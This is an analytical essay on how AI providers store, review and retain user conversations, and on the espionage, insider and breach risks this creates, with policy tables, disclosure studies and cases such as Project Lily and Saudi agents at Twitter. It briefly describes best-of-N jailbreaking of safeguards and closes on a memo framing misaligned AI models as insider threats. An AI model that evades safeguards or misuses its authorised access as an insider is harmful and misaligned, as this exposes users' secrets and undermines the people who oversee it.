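# Secrets held by AI providers: the strategic risk of stored conversations

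## Why stored conversations with AI systems are a strategic risk

A conversation log records what a person typed or uploaded to an AI system, what the system replied, the account details and the times. The provider, the company that runs the system on its own or rented servers, commonly keeps these logs for weeks, months or until the user deletes them. People use ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google) for help with contracts, symptoms, software and government paperwork, so a few providers hold material that people once gave only to a colleague, a lawyer or a doctor.

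There are four ways to use a stored conversation against the people or institutions in it. An employee or contractor of the provider can read it and misuse what it contains. A court or government agency can order the provider to hand it over. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service can break in and copy it. The provider can also use it for its own purposes, which range from the routine (training new models) to the hypothetical (putting pressure on a regulator).

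A strategic risk is one that could shift power between states, companies and citizens, as well as harm individual users. A leak of one patient's questions about an illness would seriously harm the patient but leave the balance of power unchanged. However, a foreign intelligence service that could read the conversations of several hundred officials and defence suppliers in one country would know their plans before they acted. This scenario is hypothetical, and its plausibility depends first on what providers keep.

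### The path of a prompt

Suppose the sales director of a machine-tool maker opens a personal ChatGPT account, uploads a draft contract and asks how low a price the firm could accept.

According to its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects the director's prompt and file, along with the laptop's IP address, device identifiers, the date and time, and a general location inferred from the IP address. If the director has connected a phone's address book, OpenAI also uploads those contacts, including people who have never used its services. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) has a longer list for its mobile apps, including call and message logs and screen content.

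Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the provider's server, and many providers encrypt it again in storage. But an ordinary server has to decrypt the prompt before the model can process it, so at that point the provider holds it in readable form. Confidential computing is an attempt to prevent this by processing data inside hardware designed so that the server's operator cannot read it.

Before the model replies, the service may add material from memory, a feature that keeps facts about a user and brings them into later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. When the feature began in April 2024, it mostly saved short notes in response to strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. Since 2025, a background process has also drawn on many conversations at once to compile a summary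 of the user, and OpenAI announced a more capable version in *Dreaming* in June 2026. After a few months of such use, the director's summary might well contain the employer, the customer and the state of the negotiation.

Automated classifiers check the exchange for misuse. When businesses connect a model to their own software through OpenAI's API, OpenAI by default keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, replies and the classifiers' outputs. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a conversation that its classifiers flag for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A false alarm would seem to lengthen storage as much as real misuse does, since the rule depends on the flag.

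Safety monitoring is a serious reason to keep these records. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. A classifier that checks one prompt at a time can miss this pattern, or an espionage campaign spread over many requests. Detecting such misuse requires a store of conversations, which would also be valuable to a thief.

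The retention period is how long a provider keeps a log of the exchange before deleting it. An ordinary chat in a personal ChatGPT account has no fixed retention period and stays until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

While a conversation is stored, employees or contractors may read it for quality, safety or training, a practice called human review. OpenAI allows this for four purposes: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving its models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI says it logs every access. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to trained reviewers, some of them at outside firms, after disconnecting the chats from the user's account. Disconnecting the chats is a form of de-identification, the removal of names and other direct identifiers, but it does little to protect a contract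 that names both parties in its first line. Google advises users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see.

A stored conversation may also become training data. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Jennifer King and colleagues examined 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six companies used consumer chats for training by default and some kept them indefinitely. Training is hard to undo. If a Claude user withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using their data for future training, but the data remains in training runs already under way and in finished models.

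Finally the director deletes the chat. It disappears from the screen, and OpenAI schedules its removal from company systems within 30 days. Files saved separately from the chat, and memories that ChatGPT saved from it, remain until the user deletes them too. OpenAI also exempts copies it has already de-identified and anything it must keep for security or legal reasons. If reviewers at Google have seen a chat, the company keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. A court can also suspend deletion with a preservation order, which forbids a company from deleting data that may be evidence. A US court issued one against OpenAI in 2025, in a lawsuit by the New York Times, and it covered chats that users had already deleted. The order has since ended, according to ITPro's *Could years of AI conversations be your biggest security blind spot?*.

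### Consumer, business and government terms

If the director had used an account that the employer pays for, different terms would have applied. By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API. Government customers can obtain a separate installation. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's AI platform. This version runs in government cloud infrastructure and handles only unclassified work. Oliverio (2026) reported at the end of August that it was live.

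| Account | Training by default | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal (OpenAI) | Yes, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Claude, personal (Anthropic) | Yes, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years for de-identified training copies |
| Gemini, personal (Google) | Yes, unless the user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years for reviewed chats |
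| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | No | Until the user deletes the chat, or a period of at least 90 days that the employer sets |
| OpenAI API (OpenAI) | No | Up to 30 days for monitoring logs; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil (OpenAI) | No, for public and commercial models | The announcement gives none |

Business terms restrict training more than storage. An Enterprise workspace cannot set its general retention period below 90 days, whereas OpenAI may keep a copy of a consumer's temporary chat for up to 30 days. On a business account, the employer's administrators can also open the content.

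Some API customers have negotiated zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and replies after answering. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default not offered this for its most capable models and has kept their prompts and replies for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception for some eligible businesses.

All these terms are promises by the company that holds the data, and responsibility for keeping them can pass to a new owner. OpenAI's privacy policy for individual users allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a merger or a bankruptcy.

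### The arithmetic of pooling

In some ways, but not all, keeping so much material in one place is more dangerous than scattering it. A simple calculation shows this, using percentages invented for illustration.

When 1,000 organisations each guard their own secrets and each face a 2% chance per year of losing them, an average of 20 lose them each year. If the losses are independent, the number will nearly always fall between about 10 and 30, and the chance that all 1,000 lose their secrets in the same year is effectively zero. If one provider holds all the secrets instead, and faces a 1% chance per year of a breach that exposes the whole store, the expected loss falls to 10 organisations a year. In most years there are no losses, but on average one year in a hundred all 1,000 organisations lose their secrets at once.

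Each organisation halves its own yearly risk, from 2% to 1%, by joining the pooled store, so each has a good reason to join. The harm falls on the group, and it matters most where secrets are worth more in combination, as when a thief holds both sides of a negotiation, or a ministry's plans along with those of its suppliers. A rough measure of this harm is the number of pairs of organisations that lose their secrets in the same year, out of the 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 organisations. With separate stores, the chance for a given pair is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, so about 200 pairs are exposed in an average year. With the pooled store, the chance is 1% for every pair, and the average is about 5,000. By this measure pooling is 25 times worse, and the provider would have to cut its yearly risk to 0.04%, or one breach in 2,500 years, to do as well as the separate stores.

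The calculation leaves out two opposing effects. A larger store attracts stronger attackers. An intelligence service that would never spend a year on one machine-tool maker might spend it on a provider that serves a thousand of them. If that effort raises the breach risk from 1% to 2%, the improvement in the average disappears and the risk of total loss doubles. But a provider with a larger store can also afford better defence. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes a security team on call at all hours and regular attack exercises by outside firms, which few of the 1,000 organisations could afford alone. Better defence probably outweighs the added attraction when the attackers are ordinary criminals, but this is much less clear when the attacker is a state.

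Three of the simplifications also matter. Real organisations share software suppliers, so their losses are not independent, and scattered storage is less safe than the calculation suggests. A provider can also divide its store, or let customers hold their own encryption keys, so that a break-in exposes only part of it. The third simplification understates the risk of using a provider, because it assumes that secrets move to the provider when they are usually copied. The machine-tool maker still has the contract on its own server, so its risk of losing the contract from one place or the other is about 3%. The expected loss across 1,000 organisations is therefore about 30 a year, more than the 20 at the start.

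All of this concerns theft, but the provider could use the secrets itself without a breach, because it holds all 1,000 sets from the first day. Law, contracts, encryption and its own internal controls restrain it.

### How conversation logs differ from email, search history and cloud files

A handful of companies already store much of the world's email and documents, and the same reasoning applies to them. Conversation logs differ because they can also record how a user is thinking through a problem. A search history shows that someone looked up a competitor or a disease, but the reason has to be guessed from a few words. People usually trim an email for its recipient, and cloud storage mostly holds versions of documents that someone chose to save. The sales director's chat may hold the lowest acceptable price, the argument for it, two abandoned drafts of the offer and the admission that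 the firm needs the order by March. Daniel Kelley, an ethical hacker interviewed by ITPro, described staff use of unapproved AI tools as "leaking the thought process behind the information".

The difference between chats and other stored records is one of degree, since people also write careless emails and keep old drafts in cloud folders. Email is more revealing in one respect, because it contains other people's answers and shows what people agreed to. A chat may be speculation, fiction or a passing mood, so it is better evidence of what someone was considering than of what they did.

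Chat records are also merging with other personal data. A user who connects Gmail to ChatGPT brings email into the conversation, and Stanford HAI notes that companies with many products routinely combine chats with search queries, purchases and social media activity. Memory features add a summary of the user. Someone who steals a mailbox has to work out what matters in it, but with a memory summary, part of that work is already done.

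People often use one account for both work and private life. ITPro cites a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA in which workers at over 90% of companies used chatbots, while only 40% of companies had a subscription. The figures do not show how many employees do this, but they suggest that a good deal of company business passes through personal accounts, under consumer terms, alongside questions about health and marriage. The employer may not know the log exists and cannot delete it. Conversely, when an employee takes a private problem to a work account, the employer's administrators can read it.

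## What secrets the stored conversations contain

Only the providers can see everything that people have typed into their systems. Outsiders have to rely on incidents that became public, counts by security firms that monitor office computers, and conversations that users published. These sources provide a few cases involving governments, and counts for companies and private individuals that each have their own bias.

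### Government secrets

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees the country's defences against cyberattack. In January 2026 Politico reported that its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The files were marked "for official use only", a label US agencies put on unclassified material they do not mean to release. The chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley (2026), then wrote to Gottumukkala for an explanation. CISA said Gottumukkala had permission to use the public tool on a "short-term and limited" basis. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, had reportedly reviewed the uploads internally.

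The public version of ChatGPT runs on the consumer terms described in the first section, so OpenAI could keep and read the files. Grassley asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. This matters because an internal review in Washington does not delete them from the company's servers. He did not allege that an outsider had obtained the files, but contracting documents could interest a foreign intelligence service because they may show which firms and products protect which networks.

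The Pentagon gives its staff an approved system for such work: GenAI.mil, an AI platform for unclassified tasks. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). The Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT, at the end of August. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, is also available.

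Unclassified military conversations can still contain sensitive information. Fortune (2026) reported that service members can use both ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Controlled Unclassified Information, which is not secret but which agencies must protect. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists the main uses as planning, policy, logistics and administration, for a workforce of more than three million. OpenAI also lists drafting and reviewing contracting materials, the same kind of document as in the CISA case. A foreign analyst would learn very little from one spreadsheet of fuel deliveries, but could use thousands of them from many bases to work out where forces are gathering, even though no single file was secret.

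The provider has much narrower access on GenAI.mil than on public ChatGPT. OpenAI says data on the platform stays isolated in the government environment. A former defence official told Nextgov that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers might get in. Combat planning is supposed to stay off the platform. According to Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, the department is developing separate systems for classified networks.

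Isolation determines where the data is stored, but not whether an OpenAI engineer can open a log to fix a fault or how long the logs are kept. ChatGPT Mil must store some data, because it offers files and projects, which keep material from one session to the next.

The president's own use of AI is even less clear. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a TIME account of an Oval Office meeting in December 2025, at which Donald Trump spent hours asking Grok questions with Musk present. According to an official who was there, Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok replied that many would probably celebrate. US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, although *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) notes that no evidence links Grok's answer to the decision.

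At the end of October 2026, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to the White House about the episode. They asked it to preserve the president's conversations with Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and requested a briefing by 11 November. Their questions included whether providers can train on what officials type, what keeps classified material out of the systems, and which outside parties can access the conversations. Raskin and Garcia consider the prompts and replies to be presidential records, which belong to the public under a 1978 law (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

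Published reports do not establish which version of Grok Trump used or whose account he used, so it is uncertain whether xAI could read or keep the exchange. If it was an ordinary consumer account, the company may have held a record of the question for weeks before the operation. The question would have been far more valuable to Venezuela than the answer, because it showed the president's interest in capturing Maduro, while Maduro's unpopularity was already well known. Musk reportedly heard the conversation in person, so a log would have added a risk only from other people who could reach it, such as xAI's staff or an intruder.

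### Corporate secrets

Harmonic Security, a firm that sells data protection, examined about 176,000 workplace prompts from early 2025 and classed 6.7% of them as containing sensitive material. The firm has a commercial interest in a high figure, and it chose the definition of "sensitive". The figure could also be too low, since employees who know that someone is monitoring their prompts may be more careful than usual.

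A share of prompts is also hard to translate into a share of conversations. If the 6.7% of prompts that are sensitive were spread at random, about half of all ten-prompt conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5). If they all came from a few conversations that were sensitive throughout, the share would be 6.7%. The actual share is presumably somewhere between the two. Neither figure measures harm, since a customer's email address and a plan to buy a competitor each count as one sensitive prompt.

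Independent evidence on company secrets is more indirect. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations that users had published, counted 250 disclosures of passwords, access tokens and API keys, which programs use to log in to other programs. The study also looked for internal network addresses, file paths and links to code repositories, which people tend to paste when they ask for help with a technical problem. A thief who finds a working key in a log can immediately use it to enter another system.

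A company can cancel a leaked key within minutes, but it has no such remedy when a rival learns its costs or the lowest price it would accept. Automated counts are good at finding keys, because keys have a fixed format, but much worse at recognising a negotiating position. They therefore probably miss a good part of what matters most to a business.

### Personal secrets

The study by Mollaeefar and colleagues is mainly about personal information. It covers 100,342 conversations for which users had created public links: 87,035 with ChatGPT, 10,736 with Gemini and 2,571 with Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers collected them from search engines and web archives in August 2025, and kept only what the users wrote. Pattern-matching software first replaced email addresses, phone numbers and similar details with coded placeholders. A language model on the researchers' own machine then searched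 the text for less obvious disclosures, such as a diagnosis or an employer.

The model rated each disclosure by how sensitive it was, how easily it identified someone, and whether the user had given the actual information. Asking about the format of a social security number therefore ranked below typing one in.

The software flagged 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%, and found 9,623 disclosures in them. It rated about 76% of the disclosures as low risk, 21% as high and 2.6% as critical. Critical cases included working passwords and the health records of identifiable people. The most common categories were these:

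| Category | Examples | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Home addresses, travel history | 3,485 |
| Personal profile | Names, family, occupation | 2,217 |
| Official and account identifiers | Passport numbers, account IDs | 1,030 |
| Contact details | Email addresses, phone numbers | 829 |
| Finance | Bank accounts, tax details | 447 |
| Health | Conditions, medication | 327 |
| Authentication | Passwords, API keys | 250 |

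Three privacy experts checked the method by reading 200 of the conversations. The software matched the experts' majority judgment in 77.5% of cases. It reported too many locations, often because a user had only named a city, and too few personal details such as job titles and employers. The figure in the first row of the table is therefore probably too high, and the figure in the second too low.

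The software also missed disclosures that the experts found in 31 (26%) of the 117 sampled conversations it had not flagged. If the researchers sampled at random from the flagged and the unflagged conversations, the same error rate across the whole collection would put the true share near 31%. A sample of 200 is too small to make that figure reliable, but it suggests that 8.1% is closer to a minimum for these conversations than to a best estimate. The count also excludes uploaded files, among which the reviewers found CVs and medical prescriptions.

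Long conversations contained more disclosures. Of the 2,036 too long for the model to read in one piece, 20% had at least one, and 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may lower their guard as they go on, but accept that people may simply give the background to a problem first and the specifics later. A long conversation also has more room for disclosures, so the higher rate does not show that users grow careless.

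All of these figures come from people who made a link to their chat, and they may differ from other users. Someone who has asked about a debt or an affair has little reason to create a link. Mollaeefar and colleagues conclude that private conversations probably contain more disclosures than shared ones, but they did not measure this. Shared chats could also contain more disclosures, because a chat worth sharing is likely to be longer than a quick question about a recipe, and a travel plan sent to friends contains addresses. Many users also did not understand that a search engine might list a link they had sent to one colleague, so part of the collection was never meant for the public.

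A survey of 422 people by Noé Zufferey and colleagues supports the researchers' conclusion, at least for the most intimate subjects. The chatbot users among them said they often shared details about their health, lifestyle and opinions but seldom gave names or passwords. In the shared conversations, by contrast, addresses and names dominate, and health makes up less than 4% of disclosures. People's descriptions of their own habits are unreliable, and the software may have missed vague references to illness. Still, we would expect this difference if people hold back their most private chats when they decide what to share.

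Other collections have different biases. WildChat's one million ChatGPT conversations came from people who agreed to share them in return for anonymous access, and they contain an unusual amount of toxic material. The 20 million ChatGPT logs at issue in copyright lawsuits would avoid these problems, but independent researchers cannot study them.

Whatever share of conversations contain something sensitive, the share of accounts that do is probably much higher, because a provider may hold a user's entire history. A public link exposes only one conversation, but a provider with the full history can connect an address given in March with an illness mentioned in June.

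### What the providers' policies allow

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), the Stanford study by King, Klyman and colleagues discussed in the first section, is the best overview of what companies permit themselves to do with stored conversations. It compares the policies six US developers had in force in May 2025, sorting their provisions by the principles of California's privacy law. It finds that all six train on consumer chats by default, though the evidence is weaker for Amazon than for the others. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot, Nova. Anthropic counts as training by default only because it announced in August 2025 that it would stop asking users for permission and let them opt out instead.

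King and colleagues marked Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but found that all six providers seemed to keep some chat data without a time limit, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats in their training data.

The current terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared in the first section's table, still match the main findings. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, Google said in July 2026 that it would also train on photos and other material people upload through Search, unless they opt out.

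Meta says it can use conversations with Meta AI to personalise content and advertising, except those about certain sensitive subjects, including health, politics and religion. To apply that exception, it has to identify the conversations about those subjects. Axios reports that Meta has also begun to introduce an "Incognito Chat" mode that stores nothing after answering. The Stanford results for Amazon and Microsoft show only the situation in May 2025.

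King and colleagues generally read "may use" in a company's policy as "uses" unless the company had ruled that use out. This is a sensible assumption for a user deciding what to type, but it could overstate actual practice, since a company may do less than its policy allows.

### Collection beyond the chat window

A growing share of what providers receive was never typed as a prompt. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a user's text messages on a Mac. OpenAI says the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when the user asks, and does not automatically upload the message history (Fortune, 2026). The people who wrote those messages receive no notice, even if they chose an encrypted service to keep the conversation private.

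Disconnecting an app does not remove data that has already entered a conversation. OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* explains that disconnecting an app stops Codex, the company's coding agent, from fetching new data, but earlier conversations that used the app's data remain until the user deletes them. A person who connected a work mailbox for an afternoon may therefore leave parts of it in stored conversations for years.

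Agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, need wider access than chatbots do. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can work with the apps and files on a user's own computer. On a Mac, the feature that operates other apps requires permission to record the screen. Another feature, Appshots, attaches a screenshot of the front window to a chat, along with any text the app makes available. OpenAI's example is a discussion in Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the user would also be sharing colleagues' messages.

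OpenAI's browser, Atlas, builds memories from the sites a person visits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* includes a sample memory about a planned trip to Big Sur, with the sites the traveller consulted. Users of recent Macs can choose to have pages summarised on their own device, which keeps the page contents off OpenAI's servers.

Computer History, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026, goes furthest. It records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps on a Mac, and turns them into a searchable account of the user's activity. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*, describes several limits. The feature is off by default, ignores private browsing, and takes no screenshots or sound recordings. Users can exclude apps and websites. In a company account, employees can switch it on only if an administrator allows it. OpenAI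 does not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Its predecessor, Chronicle, used images of the screen, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, calls the change a deliberate correction.

The Mac stores the recorded events in temporary files for up to 48 hours. OpenAI's servers turn these events into written summaries. The company says it keeps no copy of the event files after processing, unless the law requires it, and does not train on them. The summaries are then saved on the Mac as plain text files and stay there until the user deletes them. They are unencrypted, so other programs running under the same user account may be able to read them.

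When ChatGPT draws on a summary to answer a question, the relevant parts of the summary, and sometimes the recorded events, can become part of the chat. OpenAI may then use that material for training if the user's settings allow it, whatever protections apply to the event files. Suppose the sales director from the first section spends a morning on a cost spreadsheet and an email to the customer, then asks ChatGPT after lunch for a reminder of where things stood. The conversation could contain details of both documents, although the director uploaded neither.

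OpenAI advises users to consider pausing the feature around health or financial information, and to switch it off while talking to anyone who has not agreed to its use. A customer whose messages appear on the director's screen has to rely on the director to follow this advice.

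## Access by employees, contractors and the provider's own AI systems

A provider needs some of its staff to read conversations in order to run a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people. One of them could misuse what they read, perhaps out of curiosity or because a government has paid them. Companies also give AI agents access to internal systems, and these agents can leak or misuse data in some of the same ways.

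### Who can read a conversation

Providers publish the purposes for which staff may open conversations, but they say less about which jobs have which permissions. The last column of this table is therefore partly inferred from what each job requires.

| Role | Reason for reading | What the job can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigator | Suspected fraud, violence or hacking | The flagged conversation, the account behind it and probably the account's other chats |
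| Support staff | A user's request for help | The conversation in question and the account details |
| Engineer | A fault or a security incident | Potentially the logs of many accounts, if the fault is in the storage system |
| Quality reviewer | Rating replies to improve the model | Conversations without usernames |

A spy would probably find investigators and engineers more useful than the reviewers who read the most chats. A reviewer who receives chats without usernames would have trouble finding those of a particular minister. An investigator must be able to connect a conversation to a person, because the police can do little about a threat if they don't know who made it. An engineer may never need to read a chat, but the credentials used to repair a database can open everything in it.

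Some of the people with access work for other companies. OpenAI sends "select portions of content" to outside service providers for safety work and data annotation (labelling or rating material). It says it shares the minimum they need and binds them to confidentiality. The rules for accessing business customers' conversations are narrower. According to Usercentrics, a privacy software company, OpenAI employees may open ChatGPT Enterprise conversations only to resolve incidents, to recover chats with the user's explicit permission, or where the law requires it.

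### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts. It draws on leaked internal documents and on prompts that 404 Media had seen. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies, and the material they read can include whole conversations.

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) gives more of 404 Media's findings. Reviewers look for condescension, stock AI phrasing, too many emojis and sycophancy. They also check that ChatGPT does not claim human experience, for example by talking as if it were a chef. They flag factual mistakes only when these are obvious, and separate teams look for threats of harm or self-harm. The job reportedly pays more than $50 an hour, and one reviewer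 called it "very rote".

The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information from prompts before they see them. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, identifies the tool as a model called Privacy Filter. OpenAI warns on the model's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Short chats are therefore a particular problem. If someone asks only whether Jordan is a good choice for March, software cannot easily tell whether Jordan is a holiday destination or a job candidate. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through.

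Reviewers can reportedly also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. It sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Such a summary can single someone out even after the filter has removed every name. Suppose it describes a beekeeper who is a sales director at a machine-tool maker in a certain city. If the city has 50 such directors and one person in 500 keeps bees, there is about a 91% chance that none of the other 49 does. The reviewer could then get the person's name from a professional directory or a local beekeeping club.

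404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin reports that the company did not answer before the article came out, but pointed to a help page afterwards. OpenAI's help page on consumer data already had a section on "authorized human access" in June 2026, so the company had disclosed the practice in general terms. But the page refers to "a limited number" of authorised personnel, and few readers would take that to mean a programme with hundreds of contractors. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that they did not think users knew about it. Gemini's notice about human review is more direct.

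Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. It said this covers users who switch the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. If this is the setting that permits training, which is on by default, "switch on" may overstate how deliberate the choice is.

Two ChatGPT users then filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, meaning that they will sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position if a judge allows it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled them about how private their conversations were. OpenAI will presumably cite the June help page in its defence, and the plaintiffs will presumably cite the page's vague wording.

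The plaintiffs' figure of millions is an allegation, but it is plausible for a workforce of this size. If 300 reviewers each read 50 conversations a day for 250 days, they would read 3.75 million in a year. The risk for any one conversation would still be tiny. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and if each had only one conversation a week, reviewers would see about one conversation in 12,500. Mollaeefar and colleagues' software, however, found something sensitive in 8.1% of publicly shared chats. At that rate, the reviewers' annual total would include about 300,000 sensitive conversations before filtering.

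European law may require a clearer notice. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that before an organisation passes on people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. Constantin infers that OpenAI owed users this information when it collected their conversations, however well its filter works. The ruling does not settle whether a help page and a general reference to service providers are enough.

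Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, points out that nobody hacked OpenAI and no access control failed. Developers routinely use human ratings to train language models, but the size of the programme and its use of real chats were new. Project Lily is therefore good evidence of how many people can see private material, but provides little evidence of how many would misuse it. The best precedent for misuse comes from a social media company.

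### Saudi Arabia's recruits at Twitter

In November 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. A jury later convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo. The other, Ali Alzabarah, left the country before he could stand trial, so the allegations against him remain unproven.

Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep Twitter running, a job that did not require him to look at users' data. According to the criminal complaint, he opened the data of more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015. The data included email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses and dates of birth, which could reveal who was behind an anonymous account. Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests for information about at least 33 of these accounts. Twitter could refuse those requests, but Alzabarah could open the data without asking. Twitter suspended him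 in December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day.

Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media and public figures in the Middle East. He looked up far fewer accounts, including that of a well-known anonymous critic of the royal family. In return he received a luxury watch and at least $200,000. In August 2022 the jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, money laundering and falsifying records, among other charges, and acquitted him of several fraud counts. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000. In December 2024 an appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing. The Supreme Court then agreed to consider whether prosecutors had brought the falsification charge in the right district.

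The harm to users is harder to establish. A Saudi court sentenced Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker, to 20 years in prison over an anonymous satirical account. His sister has alleged in a lawsuit that the data taken from Twitter exposed him.

$242,000 is a very low price for a government to pay for access to its critics' identities. An AI provider's logs could be worth more because they can also contain plans and doubts that users never published, while the Twitter data mainly revealed who had written posts that were already public. AI companies know they may face similar attempts, and Anthropic issued a statement on insider threats in August 2026.

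### Controls on staff access

Under need-to-know access, employees can open only the data their work requires. This would have stopped Alzabarah, whose job required no access to user data. It also reduces the number of people a foreign government could usefully approach. If each of 300 people with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing to spy in a given year, and they decide independently, there is a 26% chance that at least one does. With 30 people, the chance falls to 3%. Outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's phrase "a limited number" whether the real figure is closer to 30 or 3,000. A provider can also reduce how many conversations staff read, for instance by giving them automated summaries instead.

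A second control is to require a colleague's approval before anyone opens a conversation. A spy then has to deceive or recruit two people. Approval works well for rare events, such as an investigator's request to see a named account, but badly for routine work, because a manager who receives 200 requests a day will probably approve them without much thought. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people must authorise access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Providers have said much less about whether the same rule protects users' conversations.

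Access logs, which OpenAI says it keeps for consumer chats, record who opened what and when. Logs helped investigators reconstruct what happened at Twitter, but they did not prevent months of alleged copying, because logs are of little use until someone examines them. Software could have raised an alarm when an engineer with no reason to open user accounts opened his tenth, long before he reached 6,000. It is much harder to detect one improper access by an investigator who has good reason to open 40 other accounts that day. OpenAI publishes figures on government requests for user data, but appears not to publish how often its own staff open conversations.

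Giving separate teams access to conversations and to users' identities can prevent any one person from seeing both. Project Lily reportedly does this in part, but the memory summaries weaken the separation by giving reviewers clues to users' identities that they may not need to judge a reply's tone.

All these controls work better against junior staff than against the people who run the company. Executives decide who needs access, appoint the managers who approve it and can dismiss a security chief who objects. The staff who enforce the rules can also break them. In December 2022 ByteDance, which then owned TikTok, admitted that employees had obtained the IP addresses and other data of journalists while trying to find the sources of leaks. The employees worked in internal audit, which investigates misconduct. ByteDance dismissed four people, including its chief internal auditor, but only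 after journalists reported on the surveillance.

A control binds executives only if it depends on someone they cannot overrule. Executives cannot overrule regulators or courts, but these usually act after the harm is done. Outside auditors can check whether a company follows its own rules, but the company chooses and pays them. Customers are in a stronger position if they can refuse access themselves. Microsoft sells its business customers a feature called Customer Lockbox, which normally requires an engineer to get the customer's approval before opening the customer's data during a support case. The feature has exceptions for emergencies and legal demands, and ordinary chatbot users have no similar control.

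### AI systems as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat AI models as potential insider threats, as they do employees. The memo, written by staff at the AI safety lab Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, concerns US government agencies and contractors, but much of the argument also applies to AI providers.

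The US government defines an insider threat as an insider using authorised access to information or systems in a way that harms national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". Because the definition does not require bad intent, it can cover an AI model whether or not the model has intentions.

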